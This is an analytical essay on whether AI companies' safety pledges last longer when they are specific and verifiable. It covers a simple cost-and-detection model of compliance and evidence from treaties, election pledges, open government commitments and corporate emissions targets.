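# Specificity and verifiability as predictors of whether AI lab pledges are kept

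## What makes a pledge specific, and what makes it verifiable?

A pledge, or commitment, is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something in the future. Some safety pledges from companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) contain a number and a date, such as a share of computing capacity over a set period. Others state a purpose, such as making sure that AI benefits humanity.

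Many of the best-known pledges come from three labs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab, so Google often signs pledges on its behalf.

There are two competing predictions about how long specific, checkable pledges last. One is that they erode first because they constrain the company more than a statement of purpose does. A numerical commitment, for example, can conflict with a budget. The other is that they last longest because people can see when the company breaks them, which damages its reputation.

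The answer matters because voluntary pledges still cover much of what laws might regulate. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits for the most capable models. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as deliberately light-touch. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

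A legislator asked to accept an accord like this in place of a statute needs to know which pledges to rely on, as does an engineer choosing an employer for its safety policy. If the first prediction is right, they should watch pledges with hard numbers most closely; if the second is right, they should ask for such numbers. It may instead matter mainly whether outsiders can check that a pledge is kept, with numbers making little difference by themselves. Finding out requires assessing specificity and verifiability separately.

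### Specificity

Specificity is how far the wording of a pledge fixes what the company must do, how much of it, and by when. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes a closely related idea in the study of treaties, called precision. It defines a precise rule as one that clearly sets out what an actor is expected to do in particular circumstances, including both the objective and the means, which narrows the room for reasonable interpretation.

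A company's pledge can leave six things open to interpretation: the action, the amount, the base from which the company measures the amount, the recipient, the deadline, and the conditions that release the company. Readers tend to overlook the base. A promise of "a fifth of our compute" (computing capacity, mainly specialised chips) could mean a fifth of what the company has on the day of the promise, or a fifth of what it has when the work gets done. If the company doubles its capacity every year, the second amount is sixteen times the first after four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) did specify the base for OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which was the compute "secured to date". The recipient can also be unclear. A company that promises money for "safety" can decide afterwards which of its teams count as working on safety.

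The conditions that release a company from its pledge are the easiest part to miss. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a list of voluntary commitments, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the firmest of these, the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds fixed in advance. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The companies can also let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the change publicly.

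Treaty drafters use the same devices. Abbott and colleagues note that most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Drafters can specify exits as precisely as duties, so a long and detailed pledge may bind less than a short one.

A practical test of specificity is whether two readers with the same documents reach the same verdict. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House, most of them in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The team attributed much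 of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and some of it to uneven documentation by the companies.

One of the vaguest promises was to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to score it. A company passed if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection met both criteria. Other researchers could have written different criteria and ended up with a different list. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a commitment state both its goal and what evidence would be enough to show completion.

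### Verifiability

A pledge is verifiable to the extent that people outside the company can find out whether the company kept it. Even a perfectly clear pledge can be unverifiable. Verification requires a measurable quantity or event, access to the records that would show it, and a person or body outside the company who is free to report the result.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early argument for checkable claims, argues that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the limited information available to the public. Vagueness and limited information are separate problems, because better wording makes a claim less vague but doesn't give the public any more information.

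Security pledges are hard to verify from public information. The companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, but a zero from Wang and colleagues means only that they did not find sufficient public documentation. A company could have strong security and good reasons not to describe it, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a company with no security. The Seoul signatories included a similar limit in their pledge, promising public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

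The role of an outsider who reports on a pledge is close to what Abbott and colleagues call delegation, which means giving third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply a rule. They treat delegation and precision as independent. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is quite precise but delegates almost no authority. Europe's original competition rules were mostly imprecise, but strong courts gave them more specific meaning over time.

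Delegation isn't quite the same as verifiability, though. A court settles what a rule means, while verification only requires that someone can see what happened and is free to talk about it. For example, governments could detect an atmospheric nuclear test with their own instruments, without an international authority.

The 2026 White House accord falls in between. Signatories should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls are working, but according to Mascellino, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The public may therefore not learn the results.

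Anthropic has gone further on access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like that of employees, and had begun working with them. This gives the evaluators the records they need to check a pledge, but how much everyone else learns depends on what the evaluators are free to publish.

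### Four kinds of pledge

Crossing the two properties gives four combinations, and AI companies have made pledges of every kind.

| | Outsiders can check it | Outsiders cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in early 2025 (Seoul commitments, 2024) | Dedicate 20 percent of the compute secured to date, over four years, to the control of superintelligent AI (OpenAI, 2023) |
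| **Vague** | Report publicly on what models can do (White House commitments, 2023) | Empower trust and safety teams (White House commitments, 2023) |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do when it finds them. The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, announced that every signatory without a framework would publish one. After the deadline, anyone could check online whether a company had published its framework and whether it covered the promised topics, such as thresholds. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the company then followed it.

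The 20 percent pledge looks at least as exact, but Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, had to rely on anonymous sources to find out whether OpenAI had kept it.

The pledge to report on capabilities is unusual because it is vague but outsiders can still check it. The companies didn't specify how much detail they would report, but a missing report is easy to notice. Wang and colleagues gave all 16 companies a pass on this pledge. They also passed every company except Apple on a related pledge to report the uses for which a model is unsuitable.

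An extremely vague pledge cannot be verified, although exact wording does not guarantee that a pledge can be. Abbott and colleagues rank rules by precision, from those that leave only narrow issues of interpretation to those where it is "impossible to determine whether conduct complies". At the vague end of that scale, even an inspector with full access to a company could not tell whether it had done enough to "advance privacy", another of the White House phrases.

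### Stringency

Specificity and verifiability don't measure how much a pledge demands. That is its stringency, meaning how much keeping the pledge burdens the company compared with what it would have done anyway. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave stringency out of their definition of legalization, and they use an example credited to Fred Schauer to show why precision is no substitute for it. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 is precise but changes nothing. A sign reading "drive slowly" is vague, but if drivers take it to mean ten miles per hour below normal, they slow to 40.

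Among the White House commitments, the one on watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent. Many companies passed only because they made no models that produce sound or images, so the commitment did not apply to them. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment. Reporting capabilities was probably easy too, since companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose whether a commitment changed what they did, which the public record mostly does not show.

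Stringency is hard to measure even when the numbers are exact. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right, but outsiders can't observe when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start or what its researchers and chips did in the meantime, and how much the delay set the company back depends on both. This matters for prediction because a company's record of keeping its promises is weak evidence about whether it will keep difficult ones if most of those in the record were easy to keep.

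### Two meanings of "kept"

People use "kept" in two senses. They may mean that the pledge's wording remains in force, whatever the company does, or that the company does what the pledge says.

Suppose a company promises, in January 2024, to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. It releases four models over the next two years. The testers get 30 days with each of the first two, 11 with the third and none with the fourth. The promise stays on the company's website unchanged throughout. A researcher who compares archived copies of the page records the pledge as kept, while another who interviews the testers records it as broken twice.

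If the company deletes the promise in 2026 but goes back to giving testers their 30 days, the first researcher reports that the pledge is gone, and the second finds nothing wrong. More trouble arises in practice if the company instead cuts the promised period to ten days and then gives testers ten days. That meets the new wording but not the old, so anyone who reports compliance has to say which version they used.

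Whether a pledge's text survives is far easier to measure than what its signatories do. The update log on the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one change after first publication, in February 2025, when more organisations joined. The log is quick to check, but it doesn't show what the signatories did to meet the commitments.

The White House commitments score very differently on survival of the text and on company conduct. They get full marks for survival because nobody withdrew them, even after the government rescinded the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued in the same year. The average company scored 53 percent for conduct, based on what Wang and colleagues could document from public sources. The true figure could be higher, because the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight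 commitments.

The only available measure of a vague pledge is often whether its text survives, because nobody has agreed on what conduct would break it. A comparison can therefore go wrong if it compares the survival of a mission statement's wording over ten years with a company's conduct under a numerical promise. Detection bias also makes vague pledges look more durable than they may be, because breaches of them are harder to record.

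## Why would specific pledges break first, and why might they last longest?

A company usually makes a pledge when keeping it looks easy. As keeping it gets harder, the company has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. The two predictions differ on how exact wording affects that decision. Economists and treaty scholars worked out most of the reasoning behind both predictions long before any AI lab made a safety pledge.

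### The case for early erosion

The argument that specific pledges break first assumes that what a company wants to do will come to differ from what it promised. It also assumes that an exact promise will be the first to constrain the company, because it leaves no easy way to comply, and that the penalty for breaking it will be smaller than the benefit.

Economists call the first problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan overall is often one that a government will want to abandon halfway through. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds houses in a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will never build dams there. Once houses stand in the plain, protecting them becomes the best choice. Builders can foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. The government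 makes the best decision available at each point and still ends up with the worse outcome.

Their second example, patents, is closer to an AI lab's position. The promise of a patent draws money into research. Once the invention exists, though, society would gain if everyone could use it freely, so a government that always chose the best policy for the moment would withdraw the protection. A pledge to spend a fifth of a company's compute on safety can likewise attract researchers, reassure customers and give legislators a reason to wait before regulating. Many of these benefits arrive early, and after the researchers have joined, the company may earn more by using the same chips to train its next product.

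Vague pledges are time-inconsistent too, since a mission to benefit humanity can also conflict with a product launch, but a company can reinterpret a vague pledge instead of openly breaking it. If it promised to "prioritise safety research", it can move half the chips to product work and count routine product testing as safety research. A company that promised a fifth of a fixed stock of chips has to hand them over or break its word. Abbott and colleagues observe that in international relations, where courts are weak, the actors an imprecise rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. AI labs have at least as much freedom. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, concludes that labs define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results.

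The cost of a pledge also tends to rise. A lab that spends on safety gives its rivals a chance to undercut it, which the same comparison describes as structural pressure on commitments to erode. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a mathematical model of two AI firms that choose how fast to develop. They assume that a firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows, so a pause of a fixed length costs more the further the two firms have advanced together. This result rests on an assumption about profits rather than a finding, but it fits the worry that a promise made early becomes expensive later.

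The premise about penalties comes from a dispute over treaties. In the 1990s the managerial school, a group of scholars, pointed out that states mostly comply with their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts equally few wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

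What Downs and colleagues call the depth of a treaty is close to the stringency of a company's pledge. In their worked example, two countries would each set tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country responds to cheating by withdrawing cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even if the punishment lasts forever, no treaty that cuts tariffs by more than about 37 percent can hold.

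If that logic carries over to AI labs, which have no treaty partners and face few formal sanctions, labs should break their demanding promises and keep their easy ones. Whether exact promises fail would then depend on whether they are also demanding, and often they are not. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set exact numbers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set exact limits that were demanding. It capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, and the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

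### The case for durability

The opposite argument starts from the fact that a promise can change the incentives of whoever makes it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the buyer thinks it is worth, so the seller has good reason to believe the limit.

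A company that makes a public pledge stakes its reputation rather than money. According to Schelling, reputation can serve as a stake only if the public learns both what the promise was and what happened afterwards. This condition concerns whether a pledge can be verified rather than how specific it is.

Exact wording also helps by leaving less room for judgment. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to specify as exactly as possible when they will carry it out, because when the moment comes both sides will want to find that the limit was never crossed. In one of his examples, the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, said in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything,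 and the announcement was hard to believe.

A specific pledge also protects against gradual retreat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later essay on military threats, Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and before long the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. No single step was big enough to punish. A lab that has promised "thorough" testing could similarly cut its testing from six weeks per model to five, then to four. If it had promised six weeks, the first cut would be a breach.

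Even when a lab acts in good faith, exact pledges may last longer because they are easier to carry out. The managerial school lists ambiguity among the main causes of non-compliance, alongside limited capacity and unexpected social or economic change. An employee trying to comply may misunderstand an instruction to "empower" a team but will know what to do when told to reserve a given number of chips.

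Kydland and Prescott also support this view. After explaining why governments abandon good plans, they recommend simple rules that people can easily understand, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them.

Schelling warns, however, that a specific number can be hard to defend. A union that holds out for $2.07½ an hour will have trouble explaining why it would not take $2.02¼, because a continuous scale has few natural stopping places apart from round figures. The number is easier to defend if it follows from a principle, such as profit sharing. Similarly, a lab that has promised 20 percent of its compute may easily persuade itself that 18 percent is enough, unless it had a reason for choosing 20.

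Oil tankers provide a good test of what exact wording achieves without verification, because regulators tried two exact rules in turn. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. According to Downs and colleagues, discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, regulators switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Inspectors could check a ship's equipment and certificate in port, whereas discharges happened at sea, where few people were watching. But the penalty also changed, because ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine for a discharge. The case therefore doesn't show how much compliance would have improved if detection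 had become easier but the fines had stayed the same.

### A model of cost and detection

A small model makes it possible to separate these effects. Let *c* be what it costs the company to keep its pledge this year. If the company breaks the pledge, outsiders notice with probability *q*, and the company then loses *L* in staff, customers and political goodwill. The expected loss from a breach is *q* times *L*, so a company that cares only about these costs keeps the pledge while

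*c* ≤ *q* × *L*.

Models of AI races already use this kind of rule. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, a developer that cuts corners on safety is caught with some probability and then earns nothing for that round.

The company can also revise the pledge openly and accept the criticism, a loss of *R*. It therefore keeps the pledge until *c* exceeds the smaller of *q* × *L* and *R*. Past that point, it breaks the pledge quietly if *q* × *L* is smaller and revises it openly if *R* is smaller.

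The numbers below are illustrative. *L* is 50, *R* is 20, and the cost of every pledge doubles each year after the company makes it.

| Pledge | Cost when made | *q* | Expected loss from a breach | Cost in years 1 to 4 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, hidden | 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | Breaks it quietly in year 2 |
| Specific, visible | 4 | 0.9 | 45 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | Revises it openly in year 3 |
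| Vague | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Lets it lapse in year 4 |

In year 2, each specific pledge costs 16 to keep. The company breaks the hidden one because the expected loss from breaking it is only 10. It keeps the visible one because breaking it would cost 45 and revising it would cost 20. In year 3, keeping the visible pledge would cost 32, so the company revises it. If the company could not revise, it would keep the visible pledge through year 3 and break it in year 4, when keeping it would cost 64.

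The vague pledge lasts longest because it requires so little, even though outsiders are least likely to catch a breach of it. It starts at an eighth of the cost of the others, which adds three years when costs double every year. The expected loss from breaking it is lower than for the hidden specific pledge, which cuts its lead over that pledge by one year.

Specificity raises *c* and verifiability raises *q*, which have opposite effects on whether a pledge is kept. People who expect specific pledges to erode first are in effect comparing the hidden specific pledge with the vague one, while those who expect them to last are comparing the visible specific pledge with the hidden one. Each prediction holds for its own comparison, and the two conflict only if "specific and checkable" is treated as a single property.

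In the model, whether a visible specific pledge outlasts a vague one depends on the numbers used. If the vague pledge cost 2 at the start instead of 0.5, the company would let it lapse in year 2, before revising the visible one. An exact pledge can also have a low cost, with *c* near zero, like the 55-mile speed limit. If companies can foresee their costs, they will tend to make exact pledges where they expect compliance to be easy.

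The example also assumes that the company considers only the current year. A company that looked further ahead would weigh the one-time penalty for revising the pledge against several years of rising costs, and would probably revise sooner.

### Revision as an alternative to breach

Of the three companies in the example, only the one that never broke its pledge changed the text. Its pledge would look the least durable if we measured durability only by whether the text stayed the same.

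Better monitoring can't keep a pledge's text unchanged indefinitely. With *L* at 50 and *R* at 20, the two ways out of the pledge are equally harmful to the company when *q* is 0.4. Below that level, each improvement in monitoring raises the burden the company will bear before it gives up. Above it, the company revises the pledge in year 3 however close the monitoring is. Monitoring then ensures that the change happens in public, which has some value, but only making revision more harmful to the company would delay it.

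Schelling explains why that penalty matters by noting that a commitment would be worthless if it could be undone by declaration. The penalty for backing out is that one's other commitments become less believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through, and they have little reason to believe a company that can change its mind without penalty. Kydland and Prescott suggest slowing changes, for instance by having new economic rules take effect only after two years. In the example, doubling *R* to 40 would delay the revision of the visible pledge from year 3 to year 4.

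However, raising the penalty for revising a pledge can backfire if outsiders can't see breaches well. Suppose a specific pledge has a *q* of 0.5, so the expected loss from a breach is 25. If the penalty for revising is 20, the company revises openly in year 3. If the penalty is 40, the company quietly breaks the pledge that same year. Attacking labs for every policy change may therefore reduce announced changes without increasing compliance. Improving monitoring first would be safer.

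Labs sometimes revise their pledges without saying so. *Silent Revision* (2026) catalogues undisclosed changes to labs' safety policies, including a dropped commitment that the announcement didn't name, mentioning only the general class it belonged to. A company that edits its text silently is penalized only if somebody compares the versions, so *R* depends on detection too.

Some revisions are also justified. Under international law, an agreement may lose its force when important conditions change, and a lab may discover that it promised to run the wrong test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell a justified revision from a weakening of the commitment. If critics punish both alike, a lab has less reason to correct a bad pledge in public.

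### How large is the penalty?

In the model, verifiability deters a breach only if *L* is large enough, and *L* may be small. Suppose it is 10 instead of 50. Even with a *q* of 0.9, the expected loss from breaking the visible pledge is then only 9, so the company openly breaks it in year 2 rather than revising it.

In arms control, detecting a violation has not always led to a strong response. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, but American officials knew of some and suspected others, and domestic politics held back the response. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" and argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

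Reacting to a broken pledge puts a burden on whoever does it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can promise each other to act safely. Some promise so they can exploit partners who will deal only with those who have promised. Others keep their own word but won't accept a loss to punish anyone who cheats. An AI company's customers are in a similar position. A customer who leaves over a broken pledge has to pay to switch suppliers, while everyone benefits from a more honest industry.

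The people who write the rules may also prefer a small penalty. Downs and colleagues think political leaders set penalties for breaking trade agreements high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let themselves cheat when domestic pressure is strong. A company drafting its own pledge is even freer to do this because it negotiates with nobody.

Timing also matters, and a single probability doesn't capture it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back from racing ahead partly because its rival will respond. When new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, the firm can build a lead before the rival reacts, and a longer delay makes it harder for the two to sustain restraint. A lab that breaks a four-year pledge in the first year and is found out in the fourth has used the promised resources for other purposes for three years. Schelling's remedy for large promises is to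 split them into instalments, so that each side can test the other's good faith while risking little. A yearly figure for compute would let outsiders test a lab's good faith in the same way.

But the expected penalty for a hidden breach could be larger than a calculation using only the public's *q* would give, because employees see more than the public does. Suppose that 15 of the 50 units of *L* come from staff, who notice a breach with probability 0.8, and the other 35 from outsiders, who notice with probability 0.2. The expected loss is then 12 plus 7, or 19, nearly twice the 10 in the original example. That is enough for the company to keep the hidden pledge through year 2. Staff add to the penalty only if they care about the pledge and could easily find work elsewhere.

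### Who decides that a pledge was broken?

People can see everything a company did and still disagree about whether it broke its pledge. *q* therefore combines the chance that outsiders see what the company did with the chance that, having seen it, they agree it was a breach. Exact wording raises the second chance, so specificity raises *q* somewhat, and treating it as affecting only *c* is a simplification.

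The numbers in the example fit this reading. Suppose that outsiders see hidden conduct 20 percent of the time, and that when they see a breach, they always recognise it if the pledge is specific but agree on it only half the time if the pledge is vague. Then *q* is 0.2 for the hidden specific pledge and 0.1 for the hidden vague one. A fourth kind of pledge is vague but visible, such as a promise to report on what models can do. If outsiders see what the company does 90 percent of the time and agree half the time, *q* is 0.45. With a starting cost of 0.5, the company keeps this pledge until year 6, longer than any of the others, and then revises it openly. However, this pledge may also have achieved the least.

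Agreement could easily be worse than that, because a company accused of breaking its word has a stake in the result. Wang and colleagues' two scorers had no such stake and still sometimes disagreed about the White House commitments. Schelling describes how a negotiator who has to back down looks for a way to reinterpret the original commitment so that it was never broken. If the company can confuse its audience about what would count as compliance, it loses less by failing to comply. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, labs don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum, so such a dispute can go on until people lose interest.

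One solution is to promise something observable, even if it isn't exactly what anyone wants. Employers, for example, pay salespeople a commission on sales because they can't measure effort. Instead of promising to test carefully, a lab could promise to publish a test report by a certain date, which anyone could check. The drawback is that the lab might publish the report on time but do the tests carelessly.

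### Keeping a promise for its own sake

The reasoning so far applies to a company that keeps a pledge only when breaking it would do the company more harm. Other companies may keep a pledge because their founders believe in it or dislike breaking promises. The managerial school also holds that states seldom violate treaties out of deliberate calculation.

Let *v* be the value that the company places on keeping its word, so that a breach costs *q* × *L* plus *v*. If *v* is 12, breaking the hidden specific pledge costs 22 in all. The company keeps the pledge in year 2, when doing so costs 16. In year 3 it revises the pledge openly for 20, although it would probably have got away with a quiet breach. Compared with a *v* of zero, the pledge lasts one more year and ends in an open revision instead of a breach. If the cost of keeping the pledge continues to double, it would take a very large *v*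 to make it last many more years.

Outsiders can't observe *v* directly, and a company with none has a strong incentive to claim a lot. A company's record under close public scrutiny reveals little about its *v*, because fear of exposure would lead a company with none to behave the same way. A pledge that is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check is a much better test.

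## What happened to specific and vague pledges outside AI?

Since at least the 1960s, political scientists have checked whether parties keep their election promises. Other researchers have since tracked promises made by finance ministries, borrowers and companies with emissions targets. Most of this work can't show whether specific pledges are kept more often than vague ones, because it leaves out the vague ones. It does show what tends to happen to numerical promises, and one collection of government commitments includes enough vague ones to compare the two directly.

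### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges in party election programmes, from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, with later government policy. Most parties that entered government kept a large share of their pledges, while opposition parties had much less success. Parties that governed alone did best, with or without a legislative majority. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be kept if the party that made it held the top executive post or if a partner had promised something similar.

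Voters expect politicians to keep fewer promises than they actually do. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises. But people can often tell accurately whether a party kept a particular promise, according to a summary of the research published by the American Journal of Political Science. The durability argument depends on people being able to recognise a breach.

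These results show how often parties keep specific pledges, but not whether they keep them more often than vague ones. Thomson and colleagues count a commitment as a pledge only if it is detailed enough for researchers to test, so their data exclude promises such as building a fairer society. Most research on promises has the same gap, because researchers can't score a promise they can't test.

A minority of the pledges in the sample also demanded very little, since the party promised only to leave a policy as it was. Thomson and colleagues analysed these separately because they expected governments to keep most of them.

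### Open government commitments

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) provides a comparison group. Its member governments join voluntarily and publish action plans, usually lasting two years, with commitments to become more transparent and accountable. Independent researchers in each country review every commitment, including the vague ones. They grade how specific the wording is, and later use documents and interviews with officials and civil society groups to grade completion as complete, substantial, limited, not started, withdrawn or unclear.

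Berliner, in the collection *Advancing Open Government and Evaluating Its Impact*, used these grades to compare 782 commitments from 33 countries. A commitment counted as kept if the reviewers graded it complete or substantial. The statistical model adjusted for other features of each commitment, such as its potential impact and whether it was new, and for how much each country tended to complete overall. An otherwise average commitment had a predicted 22 percent chance of being kept with the least specific wording and 58 percent with the most specific. Each step up the specificity scale multiplied the odds of being kept by about 1.7.

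This is the best direct evidence for the prediction that specific pledges last longer. Every commitment had a reviewer, however it was worded, so the comparison comes close to separating the effect of specificity from that of outside scrutiny. Berliner also considered whether well-run bureaucracies both write more exact commitments and complete more of them. Adding national income or corruption to the model barely changed the estimate.

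Part of the gap may come from how commitments were graded, however. Berliner counted every grade below "substantial" as not completed, including "unclear". Falla (2017), in *Why OGP Commitments Fall Behind*, studied commitments that governments had withdrawn or not started by the midpoint of their plans. Falla listed vagueness among the reasons, meaning that the text named no concrete deliverables or milestones that would let reviewers identify progress. A government could therefore have acted on a vague commitment and received no credit.

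If governments had acted on the vaguest and the most specific commitments equally often, 58 percent of the time, reviewers would have had to overlook about three-fifths of the action on the vaguest ones to produce the whole gap. That is a lot to miss for someone who interviews the officials involved, so I don't expect grading to explain all of it.

 

Specificity made no significant difference in low-income countries, where the same kind of grading applied. This is another reason to doubt that the effect comes purely from grading, although a lack of money there may have stopped specific and vague commitments alike. The grading bias is also the opposite of the detection bias that affects companies, because OGP reviewers need evidence that a government acted, while a company's critics need evidence that it didn't.

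Berliner also offers a less flattering explanation, that much of governments' progress comes from "bite-sized" commitments that matter little. The predicted chance of completion fell from 53 percent for commitments with the lowest potential impact to 40 percent for those with the highest, although the statistical evidence for this decline is much weaker than for specificity. Vossler and Foti (2018), in *When More Is More*, found a similar gap in plans that ran from 2014 to 2016. Governments substantially or fully completed 48 percent of the commitments that reviewers considered potentially transformative and 54 percent of the rest. In Berliner's data, the gap effectively disappeared in countries where many civil society groups had registered with the partnership, so outside attention may help most when a pledge is demanding.

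Governments did not complete a larger share of their commitments as the wording became more exact, which suggests that exact wording alone doesn't make them do more. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez, 2021) reviewed nearly 200 action plans from 2012 to 2020. In those years, the share of commitments that reviewers rated verifiable rose to 96 percent. Reviewers judge this from the text, so the rating is closer to a measure of specificity. Throughout, governments substantially or fully implemented about two-thirds of their commitments by the end of each plan. The commitments had not become more ambitious, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the flat rate.

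Governments may have learned to describe the same plans more exactly. Falla found that problems with the form of a commitment, including vagueness, became much rarer among the reasons for failure. The most common reason was a lack of funds or technical capacity, which contributed to one in three unfulfilled commitments and which better wording doesn't fix.

Vossler and Foti note that governments often carried out significant reforms under commitments worded too vaguely to earn the partnership's top rating. A high completion grade can also overstate what a specific commitment achieved. For example, a government that promised to publish its audits could earn "substantial" for setting up the audit system without publishing the audits.

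### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

OGP commitments had a designated reviewer. Corporate emissions targets are more like an AI lab's pledges, because companies choose their own targets and report their own results. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. The targets were exact, each with a base year, a deadline and a percentage cut. The average cut was 24 percent. The data came from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures.

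Of the companies, 633 (61 percent) reported that they had met their targets. Another 88 (9 percent) failed, meaning they were still reporting on their targets in 2021 and had fallen short. The targets of 320 companies (31 percent) "disappeared", meaning the companies stopped reporting on unmet targets before 2021 but continued to report to CDP.

Most companies with an exact target said they had met it. The rest were more than three times as likely to report no final result as to report a miss. Among companies that reported a final result, 12 percent missed their target. The failure rate rises to 39 percent if unreported targets are also counted as missed.

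Some of the silent companies had moved on to new goals. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived. It had instead set targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. But Jiang and colleagues used companies' own disclosures to work out the results for disappeared targets that were set as an absolute amount of emissions, and found that 63 percent of the companies with such targets would have missed them.

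The media covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Only a third of the sustainability reports that Jiang and colleagues found for the failed companies acknowledged the miss. Missing a target had no significant effect overall on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing one had improved companies' ratings and media sentiment, so they benefited before the target came due, as in Kydland and Prescott's patent example.

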